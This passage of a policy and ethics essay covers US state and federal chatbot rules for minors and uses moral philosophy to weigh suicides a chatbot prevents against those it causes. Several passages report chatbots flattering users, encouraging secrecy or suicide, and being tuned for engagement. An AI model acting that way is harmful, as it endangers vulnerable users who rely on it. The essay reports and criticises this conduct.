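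Illinois will learn even less, because its law does not require anyone to record which services left or where their users went. Suicide statistics are unlikely to show the law's effect. Illinois has about 12.7 million people, so at the national rate about 1,900 would die by suicide in a year. If 1% of residents had used a therapy chatbot, about 19 of those deaths would be among users. Even if losing the chatbot doubled their risk, the 19 extra deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance variation, which typically moves the state's annual total by about 44. A survey asking former users where they now go for help would be far more useful.

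### Stricter rules for minors

Many people who would accept a net-benefit standard for adults want zero tolerance for children. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them accountable for knowingly harming children. The following month, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that they would not tolerate harm to children. The first warning is narrower because it covers only harm that a company knowingly causes.

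In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. This was close to applying the product rule to one age group, although teenagers could still use the app's other features.

California and New York passed stricter laws in 2026. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that companies will also have to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. The audits could reveal more than a count of referrals,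 depending on what auditors can see and publish.

New York's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, clearly covers general-purpose chatbots. It prohibits 12 kinds of feature for minors, including replies that promote or facilitate suicide, encourage secrecy or flatter the user. Companies must also withhold these features from anyone whose age they have not checked, so adults who refuse an age check will get the restricted version. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

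The ban on replies that promote suicide is a sensible behaviour rule, but other parts of the law could make chatbots less safe. A chatbot may not use anything a minor said about their mental health in a previous session or more than 12 hours earlier. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, appear to break this rule, and the law makes no exception for safety. The law also prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions, which might stop a chatbot from checking on a teenager who mentioned suicide and then changed the subject. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can write more detailed rules, which might resolve some of these problems.

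### Congress and federal pre-emption

The best-known federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would go further than either state. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. That version would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that encourages suicide. The bill had not become law by late October 2026, when Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

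Other bills would regulate the chatbots instead of banning them. One from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House passed a package of online child-safety measures in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) notes that the Senate's versions differ. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

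A federal law could also override, or pre-empt, state laws. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In June 2026 the White House offered Congress a deal that would combine federal child-safety and age-verification laws with a block on state AI laws (Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). A House draft from that month would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That override might not affect rules about how a finished chatbot talks to users. A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but would give companies a duty of care (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

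Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with and does little for children (*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). One advantage of a patchwork is that researchers can compare states with different rules. A single national law would end those comparisons, so if Congress passes one, it should require companies to share data.

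### Whether children need a separate standard

One argument for stricter rules for children is that they cannot consent to risk as adults can. An adult who knows that chatbots sometimes give harmful advice may reasonably decide to use one anyway. This difference is smaller for adults in crisis, whose judgement may also be impaired. Teenagers are also more impulsive on average, so there may be less time for anyone to step in after a harmful reply. And they depend on adults who have a duty to look after them, so a company has someone to alert and parents have a reason to expect a say.

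Teenagers' lower suicide rate also supports caution. Suppose that, without a chatbot, 5 of every 100,000 teenagers and 15 of every 100,000 adults would die by suicide in a year. A chatbot could prevent at most 5 deaths per 100,000 teenagers, but it could cause many more.

The main argument against zero tolerance is that some teenagers have nobody else to tell. Most of the young advice-seekers in McBain's survey had not recently talked to a physician about their mental health. A teenager who fears that an alert will go to an abusive parent may tell no one. If a chatbot prevents more deaths among teenagers than it causes, more of them will die if it is taken away, and those deaths matter as much as adults' deaths.

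A ban may also push teenagers towards a more dangerous app. Suppose a chatbot adds 2 deaths a year per 100,000 teenage users, while an app operating illegally adds 10. Banning the chatbot would increase deaths if more than one in five of its users moved to the app.

For these reasons, the case for banning companion characters for minors is much stronger than the case for banning all chatbots. Teenagers who lose a companion character can still use general-purpose chatbots, which did far better in Liao's tests, whereas losing both would leave some teenagers with no one to talk to.

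## Whether lives saved can offset lives lost

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 150 of whom would die by suicide this year without it. The chatbot prevents 100 of those deaths and causes 10 others, so 60 users die. Nobody has such figures for any real chatbot, but someone who did would still have to decide whether the product was acceptable. Moral philosophers have argued about similar choices for decades.

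### The case for subtracting

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they see no moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one. They would keep a chatbot that saves 100 lives and causes 10 deaths, because 90 more people would die without it.

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Robert Levenson reasons similarly about therapy chatbots. He expects some users to die after a chatbot mishandles a crisis, and asks policymakers to compare the rate of such events with the rate among human therapists' clients. He warns that people tend to give too much weight to bad events and ignore base rates. The law professor Hank Greely also objects to demanding perfection, but puts the burden of proof on those who promote AI. Under that burden, a company could not count 100 prevented deaths against the 10 lives lost unless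 it could show that its chatbot prevented them.

Subtracting lives lost from lives saved is also less lenient than it first seems. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count well-being as well as deaths. If the 100 people saved lived only five more years on average, because many of them remained ill, and the 10 who died were teenagers who each lost 60 years, users would gain 500 years of life and lose 600. Measured in years of life, the chatbot would do more harm than good, even though more users would survive the year. Utilitarians would also condemn the company for releasing this chatbot if it could have built one that prevented the same 100 deaths and caused only four.

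### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Most people who are not consequentialists think that killing someone is harder to justify than letting someone die. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, explained this by distinguishing a negative duty not to injure people from a positive duty to help them. The driver of a runaway tram that will hit either five people or one has a negative duty to everyone on the tracks, so Foot thought he should do the least injury possible and steer towards the one. She thought a judge may not have an innocent man executed to save five hostages, because the judge would be injuring one person in order to help others.

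Foot's closest parallel to the chatbot is a hospital where making a gas would save five patients but release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits people to cause harm they foresee but do not intend, so it might excuse the staff for that patient's death. Foot thought they should not make the gas, and that if they did, the patient's relatives would probably win a lawsuit. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company can't defend the 10 deaths merely by saying that it did not intend them.

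As defined earlier, w is the number of prevented deaths needed to offset one death caused. If killing one patient to save five is wrong, w must be more than 5. The chatbot prevents 10 deaths for each one it causes, so it would still pass if w were 6 or 8. Foot did not propose a rate, and she left open whether a large enough benefit could justify killing someone. Her distinction makes the chatbot harder to defend, but it does not amount to zero tolerance.

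Foot also says, at the start of her essay, that most of us think it is right to raise a country's level of education even if statistics predict that more people will then kill themselves. She does not explain why this differs from making the gas. One likely reason is that the people at risk also receive the education, whereas the patient killed by the fumes gets nothing. Another is that no teacher urges a particular pupil to die. A chatbot that slightly raised many users' risk by keeping them up late would resemble the education example, while one that encouraged a particular user's suicide would be much closer to the gas example.

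#### Whether the company does the harm

Foot later distinguished four ways someone can be involved in the events that lead to a harm (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). The table applies these four ways to a chatbot.

| What the chatbot does | Its part in the events | Foot's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Brings up suicide unprompted and recommends it | Starts them | Doing harm |
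| Encourages a user who was about to change their mind | Keeps them going | Doing harm |
| Persuades a user not to confide in a relative who would have helped | Removes an obstacle | Allowing harm |
| Fails to notice that a user is in danger | Does not stop them | Allowing harm |

A chatbot that persuades a user to keep a secret from a relative may be doing harm rather than merely allowing it. The philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that removing an obstacle to harm can count as doing harm if the obstacle belongs to the victim. The relative's support is arguably something the user already had, and the chatbot took it away.

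The company might reply that none of its employees did anything during the conversation. But Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of Foot's distinction in which a person can do harm through an object that acts for them. He imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone, but lets it continue because he wants to reach his destination. The passenger kills that person even though he never moves. A chatbot company similarly keeps its product running because it wants the conversations to continue. If the chatbot encourages a suicide in one of them, the company has done harm and not just allowed it.

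When a chatbot merely fails to help a user who then dies, whether this is more like killing or letting die depends largely on whom the user would otherwise have told. The philosopher Frances Kamm points out that a person who is let die loses only the life they would have had with the help of whoever let them die. This is true of a user who would otherwise have told nobody. But a user who would have phoned a friend if the chatbot had not been there loses a life they would have had without its help, which by Kamm's test makes the case more like killing. So the 10 deaths caused could include some in which the chatbot said nothing harmful.

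James Rachels challenged the distinction between causing harm and allowing it with two cases. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Most people think the second man is just as bad. Quinn replies that causing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, and that neither man has any. This reply is convincing, but it does little to excuse chatbot companies. A company that knew its chatbot was failing to recognize users in danger and ignored a cheap remedy could be as much to blame as one whose chatbot encouraged them.

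### Adding up losses to different people

Quinn thought that people's lives would not really be their own if others could take them whenever the total benefit was large enough. This is close to John Rawls's 1971 objection to utilitarianism, which philosophers call the separateness of persons. Someone who endures a painful operation benefits later from better health, but the 10 people who die because of the chatbot get nothing in return, since the 100 who live are different people.

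In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would flip a coin to give each of the six an equal chance, though many people think he should obviously save the five. He would do the same if there were 50 people on one side. He argued that each person can lose only their own life, that nobody suffers a loss five times as great because four others die too, and that "suffering is not additive in this way."

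Taurek's argument undermines subtracting lives saved from lives lost, but it doesn't support zero tolerance. If numbers don't count, the 10 deaths are no more reason to withdraw the chatbot than a single prevented death is to keep it. Taurek was also writing about whom to rescue, so to condemn the chatbot for causing deaths, he would also need something like Foot's distinction.

In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit replied that a total can matter even if no single person experiences it. Taurek seems to accept that 50 headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache. Parfit argued that 50 people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with 50. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) also asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing.

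Taurek also argued that if the drug belonged to the person who needs the whole dose, he could keep it without wronging the other five, so a stranger could give it to him too. Parfit answered that people may give special weight to their own lives, but that this does not allow a stranger to do it for them. A regulator is in the stranger's position. If it flipped a coin between saving the 100 and saving the 10, an average of 55 of those 110 people would die, compared with 10 if it always saved the larger group. Few people would accept that result, and Parfit seems right that numbers matter.

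Even Taurek allowed numbers to count in one situation. A coastguard captain can reach only one end of an island before a volcano destroys it, and most of the people are in the north. Taurek accepted that the captain may have a duty to go north if the islanders, not knowing where they would be, had agreed to a policy of saving the larger group. That policy gives each of them the best chance of survival. But people who always live in the south would have no reason to agree, because they would know the policy was bad for them.

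### Justifying a risk to each user

Contractualists have turned this idea of advance agreement into a general theory. According to T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if people can justify it to everyone it affects, using principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million people with mild headaches cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death. The right choice makes the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess complaints before anyone knows who will be harmed or afterwards.

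#### Before anyone is harmed

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's argument with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as a healthy life, a parent who cared only about one child would choose the riskier vaccine. The same is true for every child, so Frick would give them all the riskier vaccine, although about 1,000 would die.

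In the chatbot case, the argument is that the average user's risk of suicide falls from 15 to 6 per 100,000. If every user has the same risk, the company can tell each of them, including the 10 whose deaths the chatbot later causes, that using it is in their own interest. The company does not have to claim that saving other people's lives justifies those 10 deaths.

Frick's defence fails if the risk falls mainly on a recognisable group. Suppose 10,000 of the million users are prone to delusions, and all 10 deaths the chatbot causes are among them.

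| | Users | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Change in risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to delusions | 10,000 | 2 | 10 | Rises by 80 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 98 | 0 | Falls by 9.9 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | Falls by 9 |

The totals have not changed, but the company can no longer say that the chatbot was in everyone's interest. Users prone to delusions are like Taurek's southerners, who bear a risk so that others may gain. Each of them has a complaint about eight times as strong as any other user would have if the company withdrew the chatbot. (The defence would still work if the chatbot prevented more deaths in this group than it caused, so being vulnerable is not enough by itself to give someone this complaint.)

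The obvious answer is to withhold the chatbot from the 10,000 or change how it responds to them. If withholding it didn't change anyone else's results, the chatbot would save a net 98 lives instead of 90. If the company had no way to treat the 10,000 differently, Frick's theory would favour withdrawing the chatbot from everyone, and 90 more people would die. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) describes this as a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Frick concedes that other principles have to supplement his when enough lives are at stake, a move Rüger calls ad hoc.

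#### When nobody knows who is vulnerable

A company might say that it cannot tell which users are prone to delusions. As far as it knew, every user would then face the same risk, and Frick's defence would apply again. Rüger thinks ignorance should not have this effect. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and lets you choose whether he kills the one hostage whose box is made of ordinary glass or leaves the other 25 slightly disfigured. If you can see who is in the ordinary glass box, contractualists say you should save that person's life.

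If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weaker one. Rüger gives death a score of 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10. A hostage's expected score is about 9.62 if the villain kills the person in the weaker box, and 9.52 if he disfigures the others. Frick's theory therefore favours the killing, and Rüger cannot see why painting the glass should make it acceptable.

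The theory would also reward a chatbot company for not finding out which users were vulnerable, because the less it knew, the more easily it could say that the product was in everyone's interest. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes judging complaints by people's objective risk instead of by what the decision maker knows. Frick also has a partial answer, that people may leave a risk unexamined only when finding out more would be too burdensome. OpenAI already flags conversations that show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it would struggle to argue that looking for vulnerable users was too burdensome. But OpenAI would still miss users who showed no signs until a delusion had taken hold.

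#### After the deaths

Once the outcomes are known, each of the 10 victims has the strongest possible complaint. But each of the 100 would also have died if the company had withdrawn the chatbot. Scanlon let the larger number decide between equally strong complaints, so he could favour keeping the chatbot. That argument fails only if people have a stronger complaint against being killed than against not being saved, which again depends on Foot's distinction.

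Assessing complaints afterwards makes a much bigger difference when the benefits are small. Suppose a chatbot caused 10 deaths, prevented none, and helped 100 million people with their homework. Nobody's complaint about losing homework help is nearly as strong as a complaint about dying, so the company would have to withdraw the chatbot. That seems right for a chatbot, but the same reasoning would prohibit delivery vans, which also kill people while bringing others small benefits. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that such principles would "rule out all action" if people applied them to ordinary risks.

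*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma. If contractualists consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

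Frick's approach also has trouble explaining why a company should compensate victims' families, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that in many cases it cannot. If the company already justified the risk to each user in advance, it is hard to say what it still owes after a death. Most people would think it owed something, which suggests that victims still have a complaint even when the risk was reasonable.

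### Identified and statistical victims

People usually care more about a victim they can identify than about a statistic. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that strangers would send money to keep a six-year-old girl alive until Christmas, but would barely react to news that a lack of tax revenue would slightly raise preventable deaths in hospitals. Families and reporters may be able to name some of the 10 people who died but never the 100 who were saved, so a regulator who relied on sympathy would tend to be too strict.

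Frick argues that favouring an identified person is sometimes right. In his example, a trapped miner will certainly die unless the company pays for a rescue. The same money could pay for safety work that cuts the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the miner because no future worker has a claim nearly as strong. With 1,000 future workers, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that the rescue would then be wrong.

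Rüger replies that this doesn't justify favouring people because they are identified. In his view, the trapped miner has the stronger claim because he faces certain death. Rüger adds that the safety work has only about a 60% chance of saving at least two workers, so even someone who judged by actual outcomes might reasonably rescue the miner.

Neither version of the argument supports banning the chatbot. When a regulator decides whether to ban it, the next 10 victims are as unknown as the next 100 survivors. A ban cannot save the people named in lawsuits, who have already died. Their cases are evidence about what may happen to others, and their families may be owed compensation, but knowing who they were does not give future deaths of the same kind more weight.

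The trapped miner is more like a user who tells the chatbot that they are about to attempt suicide. That user faces a far greater risk than almost anyone else, and the company knows which account sent the message. Frick's argument is therefore a good reason to spend heavily on responding to such users, even if the same money might slightly reduce the risk for millions of others.

### Precaution when both choices are dangerous

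In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option when each one carries a risk. Here it would forbid both allowing the chatbot, which threatens 10 lives, and restricting it, which threatens 100. In Sunstein's view, people overlook this only because they notice some risks and ignore others. The principle seems to favour the 10 over the 100 because regulators can point to a credible threat from the chatbot before anyone has measured its benefits.

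Defenders of the principle reply by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner reserves it for cases where decision makers have no reliable probabilities, would give up little by choosing the cautious option, and face an unacceptable outcome if they don't. A ban on the chatbot would fail this test because losing 100 lives is a large sacrifice. A ban on romantic companion characters for young teenagers might pass, since most of them would probably lose little more than entertainment.

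Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires precautions to be consistent, meaning that a precaution must not itself create a threat that meets the standard of evidence regulators used to justify it. If transcripts of conversations before a death are enough to show a credible threat from the chatbot, then statements from users who say it kept them alive are probably enough to show a credible threat from a ban, so a ban would probably fail the test. Preventing the chatbot from encouraging suicide passes easily, because there is no credible evidence that such encouragement saves anyone. Steel also prefers the least costly of the precautions that would work.

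These replies answer Sunstein's objection, but they make the principle less useful for deciding whether to allow a chatbot at all. The principle works best as a reason for particular safeguards. A regulator could also use it to demand better evidence from the company, since collecting data on deaths would put few lives at risk.

### Consent and profit

People can waive Quinn's right against harm. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation cannot complain merely because the surgeon exposed them to its risks. Similarly, an adult who knew that a chatbot would cut their risk of suicide from 15 to 6 per 100,000, but might occasionally make things worse, could reasonably agree to use it. No company can obtain this kind of consent today, even from users who click "accept" on a page of terms, because nobody knows the figures.

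Consent is weakest among the people most at risk. A suicidal user may ask the chatbot to agree that they should die, but the crisis itself may have produced that wish, so the request does not justify agreeing. Someone with delusions may not understand that the chatbot is flattering them. A relative whom a user attacks never had a choice. Minors are a separate problem, for the same reasons that states protect them more strictly.

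In *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and two colleagues contrast the medical maxim "first do no harm" with the conduct of companies that they say design chatbots to hold users' attention because this brings in money. They admit that doctors have often harmed patients too, but say this was mostly through ignorance or excessive zeal, not for profit. They say that chatbots' tendency to agree with users can help people with milder problems but can be extremely dangerous for those with severe ones.

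Frances and his colleagues call "first do no harm" more an aspiration than a practical guide. Taken literally, it would rule out surgery and most drugs. They want companies to test chatbots before release, report harm, and prioritize truthfulness over engagement, but they don't propose a ban. These measures are all compatible with a net-benefit standard.

The article's point about profit is harder to assess. Profit does not make a death worse for the victim, and drug companies also profit from products that save lives. The article blames advertising revenue, but ChatGPT carried no advertisements when the article was published. Still, a company that sells subscriptions also wants people to keep coming back, and profit gives outsiders a reason to distrust a company's own estimate that it prevents 100 deaths.

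It also matters whether the company had to cause the 10 deaths to prevent the 100. In another of Foot's examples, merchants sell cooking oil they know is poisonous. They do not want anyone to die, but she says they are still murderers, because earning a living cannot justify the deaths. If some of the 10 users died because the company had made its chatbot more flattering to increase use, and the flattery saved nobody, then the flattery served only the company's income. The 100 lives saved cannot offset those deaths, because the company could have saved the same people without the flattery.

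### A mixed position

These arguments are compatible. Someone could prohibit certain behaviour absolutely, judge the product as a whole by its net effect, and still require the company to remove any avoidable harm, even when the net effect is good. This goes further than Freedenthal's view, described earlier, because it adds a duty that continues after the product has met the first two standards.

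The absolute limits would cover replies such as encouraging a user to die. A company could not defend such a reply by pointing to the 100 people it saved, because encouraging one user's suicide does nothing to keep another alive. No company can guarantee that its chatbot will never produce a prohibited reply, so the limits would apply to what the company designs its chatbot to do and what it knowingly leaves unfixed.

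A strict critic could reasonably object that a limit is not absolute if the company releases a chatbot knowing the chatbot will sometimes break that limit. Foot's hospital example shows that it is not enough for the company to answer that it didn't intend the harm. The company would also have to show that its chatbot reduces the risk for each recognisable group of users, or protect the groups for which it doesn't, and show that the company corrects each failure it finds.

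A company must remove avoidable harm even if its product has an excellent record. Suppose that six of the 10 deaths follow replies that the company could prevent without affecting anyone else. It must prevent those replies, just as a tram driver with working brakes may not run over one person and justify it by the five he missed. The other four deaths happen because the chatbot talks openly about suicide, which is also how it saves the 100.

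Now suppose that a new safeguard would prevent three of those four deaths but drive away some users, five of whom would die. A consequentialist would reject the safeguard because it would lead to two more deaths overall. Someone who thought that causing a death was twice as bad as failing to prevent one would add it, because the three deaths prevented would count as six, which is more than five. The mixed position does not settle this case, because its supporters can disagree about how much worse it is to cause a death. They would add the safeguard only if they thought it was more than about 1.7 times as bad as failing to prevent one.
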